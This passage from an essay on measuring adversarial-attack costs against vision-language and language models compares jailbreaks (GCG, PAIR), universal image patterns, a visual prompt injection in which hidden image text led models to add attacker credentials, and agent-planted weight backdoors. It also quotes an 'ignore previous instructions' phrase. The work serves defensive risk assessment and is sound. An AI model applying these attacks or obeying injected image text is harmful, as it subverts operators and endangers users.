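C(τ) is infinite if the attack never reaches a success rate of τ. On a later version of Tulu 3, the cost of 50 per cent success was infinite for both GCG and PAIR (which uses a second model to rewrite the request after each failure). Yet GCG succeeded on 31 per cent of requests and PAIR on 42 per cent. C(τ) is most useful when the attacker's goal determines τ. Otherwise, it is safer to report C(τ) at two or three values of τ.

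Cost per success divides everything spent by the number of successes. For a universal attack with fixed cost F, marginal cost m and success rate s on N images, it is

$$K(N)=\frac{F+Nm}{Ns}$$

For attacks that start afresh each time, *TRACE* (2026) gives the simpler formula, the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. The number of attempts cancels out of that formula, but N doesn't cancel for a universal attack, so its cost per success means little unless the paper states N. Readers also need F and m separately to calculate it. The software toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) already makes a similar split for language models, between the cost of finding an attack and the cost of sampling harmful answers with it. It records queries, elapsed time and operations.

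A fourth measure is the marginal cost of one more percentage point of success. If attack 2 costs more than attack 1 and succeeds more often, this is

$$\frac{C_2-C_1}{100\,(s_2-s_1)}$$

It tells the attacker whether the better attack is worth its price, which an average over all successes can't do.

The fifth option is to report a set of attacks instead of a single number. One attack dominates another if it costs no more, succeeds at least as often, and is better on at least one of the two. Removing every dominated attack leaves the efficient set, or Pareto frontier. An attacker who cares only about cost and success has no reason to choose an attack outside this set, however much they value a success.

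Some papers report a ratio of success to the queries or computation used. *HogVul* (2026), which attacks software that looks for vulnerable code, reports the success rate per query. Ehghaghi and colleagues define "average efficiency" as the area under the curve of success against computation, divided by the largest amount of computation. This formula gives an average success rate, which has no unit, but their results table reports it per trillion operations, so the two are inconsistent. Success rate per query and success rate per unit of computation can both be high for an attack that rarely succeeds, if it uses very few queries or very little computation.

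### GAP, DO-UAP and C-PGC on one dataset

*Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, from October 2024, reports hours and success on MSCOCO for every attack on the same six models and GPU, so the attacks can be compared directly. Besides DO-UAP and C-PGC, the researchers tested GAP, an older generator-based attack whose loss they adapted to images and text. The table averages text and image retrieval. The last column gives the extra hours for each extra point of success, relative to the next faster attack in the efficient set.

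| Attack | Hours per pattern | Average success | Points of success per hour | Hours per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 5.21 | 89.3% | 17.1 | – |
| DO-UAP | 5.63 | 95.9% | 17.0 | 0.06 |
| C-PGC, 2 passes | 6.51 | 91.5% | 14.1 | outside the set |
| C-PGC, 40 passes | 130.13 | 96.4% | 0.7 | 209 |

GAP ranks first on success per hour, but few attackers would accept a success rate 6.6 points lower than DO-UAP's to save 25 minutes. Each of DO-UAP's extra points takes less than four minutes, while C-PGC needs about 125 more hours to add another 0.6 points, which costs $249 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

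Under each of the other measures, the best method depends on the limit. Only GAP finishes within 5.5 hours per pattern, while DO-UAP is best with six hours and C-PGC is best with 140. GAP takes the fewest hours to reach 85 per cent, DO-UAP takes the fewest to reach 95, and only C-PGC with 40 passes reaches 96.

C-PGC's place in the efficient set is also fragile. It leads DO-UAP by only 0.6 points on average over the six models, and that entire lead comes from BLIP, on which it is about 8 points better. On the other five, DO-UAP averages 97.5 per cent and C-PGC 96.6, so DO-UAP dominates. DO-UAP also dominates C-PGC on Flickr30K, where it even beats GAP on success per hour, by 16.0 to 14.8. C-PGC's average lead is too small to establish that its longer run increases success at all, so papers that publish an efficient set should show which members drop out when one model or dataset changes.

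### How the cost per success changes

If m is zero, the cost per success is F/(Ns), and the ranking is the same as for success per hour, with GAP first, however many images the attacker alters. If each altered image costs something, the ranking depends on N. The table assumes $2 per GPU-hour and 10 cents to place each image, for instance to pay for accounts.

| Images altered | GAP | DO-UAP | C-PGC, 40 passes |
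|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.79 | $11.85 | $269.96 |
| 100 | 22.9 cents | 22.2 cents | $2.80 |
| 10,000 | 11.3 cents | 10.6 cents | 13.1 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 11.20 cents | 10.43 cents | 10.40 cents |

DO-UAP becomes cheaper than GAP at about 10 images, and C-PGC becomes cheaper than DO-UAP at about 400,000. As an attacker uses a pattern on more images, F makes up less of the total cost and failed placements make up more. If placing an image cost $1 instead, C-PGC would become cheaper than DO-UAP at about 40,000 images.

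The clean rate can change the comparison more than the number of uses can. Suppose Kim and colleagues' universal pattern and their weaker baseline cost the same to make and place. On MiniGPT-4, a success with the baseline costs twice as much as one with the pattern by the reported rates, but 18 times as much by the corrected rates. On LLaVA-1.5, where the clean rate is low, the correction only raises the ratio from 3.6 to 5.0. Cost per success should therefore use the corrected rate wherever the model's answers vary by chance.

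The success criterion can matter even more. VisInject reports that 66.4 per cent of answers were disturbed and 0.756 per cent contained traces of the target phrase, so a trace costs about 88 times as much as a disturbed answer. This ratio doesn't depend on the price of a GPU, and leaving out BLIP-2's answers doesn't change it, because none of them were disturbed or contained traces. It does depend on who judges the disturbance. With the judging model's stricter rate of 46.6 per cent, the ratio falls to 62, although Liu and Lao describe the gap as about 90-fold in both cases.

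They also report that each optimisation took about 7 minutes with two surrogates and 19 minutes with four on an H200, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, all 21 runs would have taken roughly four to five hours in total. That is about four seconds per disturbed test answer, five minutes per trace and more than two hours per verbatim phrase.

The last figure rests on only two successes, and if the answers are independent, its confidence interval runs from about 900 to 27,000 answers per success. The "ignore previous instructions" phrase left no trace in any answer, so the observed number of answers per success is infinite and a lower bound is more informative. If the 945 answers are independent, they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, which means that a trace requires at least about 300 answers on average.

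### The case for a single score

Readers might prefer one number that combines all of this. For an attack with success rate s, perturbation budget ε, H GPU-hours and Q queries, the simplest version would be

$$\text{score}=s-a\,\varepsilon-b\,H-d\,Q$$

The weights a, b and d determine how many hours count as much as one brightness level or one query. They depend on the attacker. If only software reads the images, a is close to zero. An attacker with idle GPUs has a low b, and one who can't risk losing an account has a high d.

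Suppose pattern A takes $12 of GPU time and no queries, and works on 400 of 1,000 images. Pattern B takes $2 of GPU time and 20,000 queries, and works on 600. A costs 3 cents per success, and B is cheaper per success if a query costs less than 0.08 cents. At the prices and request size assumed earlier, a query costs about 0.02 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.6 cents on Opus 5.5. So B is more cost-efficient than A against Haiku but less so against Opus, ignoring any risk of detection.

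Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid some of these exchange rates by measuring every part of an attack in arithmetic operations, which puts gradient steps and calls to a helper model on one scale. This method works less well for a closed victim model, because an outsider doesn't know how many operations a query takes and pays the provider's price instead. Operation counts also don't measure how visible the change is or how likely the provider is to notice the queries.

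Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a combined score for attacks on language models. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores

$$1-w\left(\frac{k}{k_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where k is the number of calls to the victim after the first, k_max is the upper limit on these calls, and the researchers set the weight w to 0.2. They recommend reporting the average score alongside the ordinary success rate.

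Their results show that such choices can change a ranking. On the model Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded on 46 per cent of requests, PAIR on 31 per cent and PAP, which rephrases a request persuasively once, on 25 per cent. With the penalty, the scores are 39.0, 24.8 and 25.0, so PAP moves ahead of PAIR. PAIR's scores on all three models are exactly 80 per cent of its success rates, so every success received the full penalty. This implies that the researchers scaled each attack's penalty by its own limit, 20 steps for PAIR and 250 for GCG. A PAIR success after 20 calls loses 0.2, while a GCG success after 125 calls loses 0.05, although a provider watching for suspicious traffic would presumably worry more about the 125 calls.

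Still, people who make decisions need a ranking. A security team that can fix only one weakness this month can't act on a set of curves, and choosing the attack with the highest success rate gives every cost a weight of zero. The proposal that BSI published makes a related argument about workload. An evaluation laboratory may have only a few months, and about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title appeared from 2022 to 2024. Rating the attacker that each attack requires would let the laboratory skip papers on attacks that are out of scope. For this purpose, rough shared weights may be more useful than exact weights that differ from paper to paper.

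A sensitivity analysis gives decision-makers a ranking and shows how far to trust it. The researcher varies the weights over a plausible range and reports where the order changes. In the MSCOCO comparison, the only weight is the value of one more point of success. DO-UAP is the best choice if a point is worth between 4 minutes and 209 hours of GPU time, a range of more than 3,000-fold, so most attackers would choose it. On Mistral-7B, PAIR beats PAP only if w is below 0.19, so their order at 0.2 is nearly arbitrary. GCG stays ahead of both until w reaches 0.6. A combined score is therefore a reasonable summary for a named attacker, provided the paper also reports the separate quantities and the weights at which the ranking changes.

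### What a paper should report

Readers can calculate any of these metrics for their own case if a paper gives the following details.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Weights, output probabilities or text only, for the victim and each surrogate |
| Universality claimed | Images, prompts, tasks or models, each tested on examples kept out of the optimisation |
| Size of the change | The norm and ε, or the patch area, with results at several values |
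| Success criterion | The exact rule or judge, the judge's error rates, and the clean rate on the same inputs |
| Training data | Source and number of images and captions, and passes over them |
| Hardware and hours | GPU model, time to make the pattern, and time to apply it to one image |
| Failed runs | Settings tried, patterns discarded, and the hours both took |
| Queries | All requests to the victim, including tests and failures, and how many the provider flagged |
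| Models tested | Exact versions, parts shared with a surrogate, and every result rather than only the best |
| Image processing | Resizing, cropping and compression between the attack and the model |
| Deployment budget | Share of images altered, and how the attacker chose them |
| Uncertainty | Number of independent runs, and intervals that treat answers about the same image as related |

Most of this takes only a line or two to report, and some recent papers already provide the harder items. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* gives the mean and standard deviation over four runs at each ε. *STROKE* (2026), an attack on image classifiers, reports success at limits of both 5,000 and 10,000 queries and counts each failed attack as using the whole limit.

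Three papers from 2026 show what tends to go unreported. Liu and Lao report much of what the table lists. They state the attacker's access, ε, the seven phrases and seven images, the GPU and the time per run. They also publish the answers, so anyone can apply a different success criterion. However, they give the verbatim rate without an interval, and their time per run excludes training the second network.

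The 2026 version of Kim and colleagues' paper reports the clean rate and the effect of JPEG compression, which many other papers omit. Its reporting of fixed cost is less complete, because it doesn't name the GPU and the hours it reports exclude the search for the most vulnerable layers.

For Shahgir and colleagues' SPARK, the entry under universality would be "none", but the other rows still apply. The researchers plot success against operations per attack for increasing numbers of steps, which shows the whole curve S(B) instead of one point. They also test on image categories held out of training. But the operations per attack count only the computation for each additional attack, not the training of the generator on 50,400 image pairs. Their operation counts allow a rough estimate of that training, assuming that a training step through the surrogate encoders takes as much computation as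 an attack step and a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward one. Each pass over the training pairs would then take about as much computation as attacking 1,700 images with PRAFAttack. The reported saving of about 100-fold is therefore realistic for someone who downloads the published generator or alters a very large number of images, but not for someone who trains a generator to attack a few hundred.

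## How should attack costs enter a risk assessment?

Hours, queries and dollars measure what an attack requires, but an assessor also has to judge who could carry it out and whether they would bother. Assessors of conventional security products judge who could carry out an attack by rating its "attack potential". Whether an attacker would bother depends on what they would gain.

### Five factors

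The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Under their method, *CEM:2022* (2022), an assessor adds up points for the same five factors as in BSI's proposed table. Most quantities that researchers measure for universal attacks fit one of these factors.

| Factor | Points | What to measure for a universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0–19 | GPU time, failed runs, and the waiting that rate limits cause |
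| Expertise | 0–8 | Whether the attacker runs published code or has to adapt the method |
| Knowledge of the target | 0–11 | Access to weights, the encoder's identity and the image-processing settings |
| Window of opportunity | 0–10 | Queries, flagged requests, accounts and the deployment budget |
| Equipment | 0–9 | GPU type and memory |

A total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker with "basic" potential can succeed. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10–13), moderate (14–19) and high (20–24). One factor can partly make up for another. For example, better equipment can save time.

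On these bands, DO-UAP's claimed 23-fold saving over C-PGC, which cuts computing time from 5.6 days to under six hours, lowers the score by one point. A rate limit can change the score more. Suppose an expert (6 points) needs 70,000 queries to a closed model. At 50 requests a minute, the attack takes 23 hours, which adds no points for time and 1 for opportunity. At 5 requests a minute, it takes almost ten days, which adds 2 points for time and 4 for opportunity. The total rises from 7 to 12, and the attack moves from basic to enhanced-basic. An attacker with several accounts could avoid much of this delay, so the assessor should score the whole plan rather than one account.

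Common Criteria has no separate factor for success rate. Its basic model leaves out an attack's reliance on unlikely chance events, though an assessor may use that reliance to justify a different rating. The point values are conventions, which the method describes as not mathematically proven. It allows adjustments for particular technologies, but nobody has calibrated the values for VLMs.

### Scoring the finding and the using separately

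The general method gives one score for the whole attack. For smartcards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) splits this score into identification (the effort of creating and demonstrating the attack) and exploitation (the effort of repeating it on another card). For exploitation, the assessor assumes that a different person repeats the attack with a full script from the first. The assessor scores each phase and adds the two scores.

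This split matches the fixed and marginal costs of a universal attack. The table applies the smartcard points to an attack on 10,000 images with a public encoder. It assumes that an expert needs up to a week to develop either attack, and that the image-specific attack takes 3 seconds per image, as SGA did on ALBEF. The smartcard guidance replaces the window of opportunity with access to samples.

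| Factor | Universal, finding | Universal, using | Image-specific, finding | Image-specific, using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

The two attacks are equally hard to find, but the universal one is much easier to use. Someone with no expertise and an ordinary computer can add a finished pattern to 10,000 pictures within an hour, whereas the image-specific attack needs a GPU for more than eight hours and a person who can run the code. Under the guidance, even a high-end GPU card is standard equipment, so the hardware adds little to either score. Both totals, 10 and 15, are below 16, the minimum score for a product to be rated as having any resistance on the smartcard scale.

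The smartcard rule for a secret master key shared by all cards fits universal attacks especially well. If the first attacker extracts the key, exploitation normally earns no points, because everyone who receives the script also receives the key. A universal pattern is similar when many systems use the same encoder, although, unlike a master key, it doesn't work every time.

According to the guidance, full sharing is a worst case, since rival criminals may keep their methods to themselves. But researchers usually publish theirs. Liu and Lao released their universal pictures, code and attacked photos, along with a free demonstration page where a visitor picks a target phrase, uploads any photo and downloads the attacked version. The visitor can get an attack this way in a few minutes without a GPU, although it will usually disrupt the model's answer rather than make the model produce the phrase.

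### When an attack pays

Points measure how hard an attack is, but they don't show whether anyone would want to carry it out. Common Criteria treats motivation separately and warns that it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from it. For an attacker who wants money, a simple condition does part of the work. Let N be the number of altered images, p the chance that each one succeeds, g the gain per success, F the fixed cost and m the marginal cost. The attack pays if

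$$N\,p\,g>F+N\,m$$

Moving the marginal cost to the left gives N(pg − m) > F. If pg is greater than m, the attack pays once

$$N>\frac{F}{p\,g-m}$$

If pg is no greater than m, a universal attack is never profitable, however many images the attacker alters. This break-even point is relative to not attacking, whereas the earlier ones were relative to an image-specific attack.

Suppose a seller of banned goods needs advertisements to pass a moderation model. All figures in this example are assumed. The model blocks every unaltered advertisement but lets through 20 per cent of those altered with the adversarial pattern. An altered advertisement costs 5 cents to place and earns 10 cents on average, because each one that gets through earns 50 cents. Making the pattern costs $2,000 in skilled labour and $120 in GPU time, which is enough for ten patterns at the $12 estimated for DO-UAP.

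| Case | Fixed cost | Average gain per advertisement | Cost to place it | Advertisements needed to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller pays for a new pattern | $2,120 | 10 cents | 5 cents | more than 42,400 |
| Seller downloads a published pattern | $0 | 10 cents | 5 cents | 1 |
| Published pattern, stricter account checks | $0 | 10 cents | 12 cents | never profitable |
| Published pattern, half the success rate | $0 | 5 cents | 5 cents | never profitable |

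When F is zero, the condition reduces to pg > m, which doesn't depend on N. A seller with fifty advertisements then has the same reason to attack as one with fifty thousand, so publication can attract many small attackers. Making patterns more expensive to compute no longer protects the operator, so the only remaining defenses are to lower the success rate, lower the gain or raise the cost of placing each image.

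Publishing the pattern also helps the operator, who can download it and test the model against it before any seller does. If the operator finds a filter that halves the pattern's success rate, the attack in this example is no longer profitable.

### An attacker who needs one success

The average cost per success is nearly irrelevant to an attacker who wants a single severe failure. Suppose a haulage firm would save $100,000 if a road-monitoring system missed one particular crash. At a fixed cost of $2,120, the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 2.1 per cent, leaving aside the risk of being caught. This holds even though the firm can't spread the fixed cost over thousands of images. An attacker who wants to cause harm rather than save money may not compare gain with cost at all, in which case the only limit is the attacker's budget.

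The assessor therefore needs the attack's chance of success on the event that matters. The high success rates in *Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* don't provide it, because they were measured on frames the attacker was free to choose.

The risk also depends on how the system combines frames. If it raises an alarm when the model recognises a crash in any one of ten frames, an attacker trying to hide a crash has to fool the model on all ten. With a 90 per cent chance of success per frame, the attack works 35 per cent of the time if the frames are independent, and closer to 90 per cent if they are nearly identical. Causing a false alarm is much easier, because one success is enough. Even a 10 per cent chance per frame gives a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent frames.

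The Common Criteria rule for combining attacks suits this kind of risk. The assessor lists the possible attack scenarios, and the product fails if any one of them succeeds below the claimed level of resistance, even if all the others would be expensive. This rule is better than an average for accident monitoring, but it would probably be too strict for advertisements that cost society a few cents each.

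### What NIST and the EU ask for

Neither NIST's taxonomy of attacks nor the EU's AI Act requires figures for the cost of an attack. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as voluntary guidance. They ask researchers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, because stronger attacks later broke many published defences. They also want developers to try to break their own defences. But they don't recommend how much risk to accept, and they deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use a system.

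Their argument for testing before deployment, however, depends on cost. Testing can't prove that a model is safe, but it can eliminate enough attacks that the remaining ones exceed "would-be attackers' threshold of effort or capability". To tell whether a system has reached that point, an assessor needs some estimate of the effort the remaining attacks require.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the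 article does not require them to declare an attack success rate, a number of queries or a price.

Cost figures could still help a provider comply. The measures have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and evidence that an attack costs far more than it could earn supports a claim that they are appropriate. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the provisions and aim to inform that work, so the measurement methods are still open to influence.

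There is time to develop one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products under existing EU safety laws. Annex III includes safety components for managing road traffic, so the earlier date would probably apply to some accident monitors.

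Effort ratings are already a formal part of EU certification, though not for AI. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) adopts the smartcard guidance for the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme. BSI's proposed rating table for image recognition would apply a similar approach to AI models.

### Why not use a cheaper attack?

One objection to putting so much effort into measuring universal attacks is that few criminals would choose them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector that compares how web pages look. Among 4,600 pages the detector was unsure about, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising noise. In another case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get past a face-recognition check as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

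The phishing sample contained only pages on which the detector had low confidence, so it would have excluded any optimised attack that produced a wrong answer with high confidence. Still, the cases show that attackers have little reason to rent a GPU when they can succeed with an image editor or a wig.

Attackers can also write instructions into an image for the model to read. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports tests by the security company DeepKeep on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The company hid instructions in an image in a public code repository, for example as white text on a white background. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. Skewed text got past scanners that look for writing in images, but the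 model could still read it.

DeepKeep's account gives no success rates, so nobody can calculate a cost per success. But an attacker can make such an image in minutes without knowing the model's weights. The image can also make the model take a specific action the attacker chose, which universal noise has mostly failed to do.

A third route is to tamper with the model itself. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the weights of open VLMs in November 2026 and asked them to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a faint pattern in the image activates. The agents edited the weights directly, without training, and designed the pattern at the same time. Three content-moderation models then labelled 93 to 100 per cent of the unsafe images with the pattern as "safe". The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels, a quarter of the change that many universal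 attacks make.

The five successful runs on these models each cost between $9.80 and $29.12 in agent fees and took one to two and a half hours. A safety filter stopped a sixth run after $8.34 in fees. With that run included, the average cost per working backdoor was about $21. These figures leave out the rented GPU, which would add $2 to $5 at the price assumed earlier, and the researchers' work building the agents' tools.

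A backdoor costs about as much as a DO-UAP pattern, which takes $12 of computing, and is far more reliable. But it works only if the operator installs the altered model or an insider swaps it in, whereas a universal pattern works on the model the operator already has. An operator who downloads weights only from the original developer and checks that the files are unchanged blocks most of the ways to introduce a backdoor, but is still exposed to universal patterns.

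The sensible reply to the sceptic is to rate every route to the same harm. If route r costs the attacker C_r, the cost of causing the harm is

$$C=\min_r C_r$$

Suppose a hidden instruction costs $5, a universal pattern costs $500, and both achieve the attacker's goal. Training a more robust encoder then doesn't raise C, because the attacker will use the instruction. Once the operator blocks hidden instructions, C rises to $500 and depends on the cost of the pattern. The measurements therefore matter most for operators who have already dealt with the cheap attacks. They also matter where the cheap attacks don't fit the goal, such as when an attacker wants to spoil thousands of descriptions without leaving readable text for a reviewer to find.

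### Costs that can only fall

The other main objection is that a measured cost is at best an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest possible attack. If researchers broke a model for $500, a better attacker may already know how to do it for $5. Published GPU hours aren't even a full upper bound, because they usually leave out failed runs and labour.

A low attack cost is stronger evidence about a system's security than a high one. A complete account of a successful $12 attack proves that the system is vulnerable to anyone with $12 and the necessary skill, while a failed $10,000 attack shows only that one method failed. An assessor can therefore use costs to reject a system with some confidence, but needs other grounds to approve one, such as strong adaptive testing or a limit on the harm a wrong answer can do.

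Labour is the part of the cost most likely to fall. In the advertisement example, it makes up $2,000 of the $2,120. If an agent could do the work for $30, about the cost of the most expensive backdoor, F would fall to $150 and the seller would need just over 3,000 advertisements instead of 42,400. Dabholkar and colleagues tested agents on editing weights, not on making universal patterns, so the $30 is a guess for this task. It is plausible because their agents inspected unfamiliar models, formed hypotheses, diagnosed failures and revised their edits, while an attacker making a universal pattern can start from published code.

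A risk assessment should date every cost and calculate a future case alongside the present one. An assessment that will guide decisions for two years should include one case with almost no labour cost and another with F set to zero. If the system is acceptable only because skilled labour is expensive, the operator should know that before agents become cheaper.

### A range of costs, and when to measure again

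A range is more useful than a single estimate because it shows which uncertainty matters. In the advertisement example, F could be anywhere from $0 to $2,120 and p from 10 to 20 per cent. Whatever the value of F in that range, the attack eventually pays off at a 20 per cent success rate but never does at 10 per cent. The assessor should therefore use the next day of testing to measure the success rate rather than to count GPU hours more exactly. If the rate is about 15 per cent, a test on 200 unrelated images would estimate it to within roughly 5 points.

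The estimate also becomes outdated when the system changes. After an update, the assessor needs to retest the old patterns, because attackers can reuse them for free, and then measure the cost of making a new one. If the old patterns fail but a new one takes three hours to make, the update has delayed attackers very little.

A change that looks technical can alter the result. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantised a backdoored document-reading model, the backdoor still worked on 96 per cent of images at 4 bits but on none at 8 bits, where the model's ordinary answers also changed. On one moderation model, a backdoor made by one agent survived 8-bit storage completely, while one made by another agent almost disappeared. Universal patterns may react differently, but the assessor should test the exact version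 that the operator runs. New attack code, a change in image processing or a large fall in the price of agents are also good reasons to repeat the assessment.

### Comparing defences by cost

A defender with a limited budget can compare defences by how much each one raises the attacker's cost. If a defence costs D and raises the cost of a given amount of harm from C₀ to C₁, its return is

$$R=\frac{C_1-C_0}{D}$$

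D has to include the harm to honest users, such as lower accuracy and false alarms. C₁ has to be the cost after the attacker has adapted, for instance by making new patterns that survive a smoothing filter.

The table covers the seller who has a free pattern and wants to get 10,000 advertisements through, for a total gain of $5,000. All the effects and prices are assumptions. With the new encoder, the published pattern stops working, and an agent makes an equally good one for $150.

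| Defence | Attacker's cost | Attacker's profit | Defender's cost | Return R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $2,500 | – | – |
| Smoothing that halves the success rate | $5,000 | $0 | $1,000 | 2.5 |
| Account checks that raise placement to 12 cents | $6,000 | −$1,000 | $5,000 | 0.7 |
| Smoothing and account checks | $12,000 | −$7,000 | $6,000 | 1.6 |
| New encoder | $2,650 | $2,350 | $20,000 | 0.01 |

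Smoothing returns the most per dollar but leaves the seller at break-even, so a slightly better pattern would make the attack profitable again. Account checks return less per dollar but turn the attack into a loss. Together, the two raise the attacker's cost by $9,500, more than the $6,000 sum of their separate effects, because the seller has to place twice as many advertisements and pay more for each. Return per dollar therefore helps identify cheap improvements, but the defender should choose the least expensive combination that removes the profit with some margin.

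Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences by their Pareto frontier over qualities such as accuracy and robustness, and the attacker's cost can be added to these. They also warn that adversarial training may become prohibitively expensive for models that combine several kinds of input, which would raise D for VLMs.

The same comparison applies to other attack routes, such as backdoors. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to each model's weights and asked whether someone had edited them. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. If such an audit costs about as much as planting the backdoor, it is well worth paying for when installing models from unknown sources. However, the attacking agents were not told to hide from an auditor, so this result also needs to be repeated against an attacker who adapts.

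Against the firm that wants one crash to go unseen, the defender should compare how far each defence lowers the chance of success within the attacker's budget. Dollars added to the attack's cost per dollar of defence is the wrong measure here, because doubling a cost of $2,120 would hardly deter the firm. If the pattern hides the crash from the first model 90 per cent of the time, and a second model with a different encoder misses it in only 10 per cent of those cases, running both and acting on either alarm cuts the chance of a missed crash from 90 to 9 per cent.
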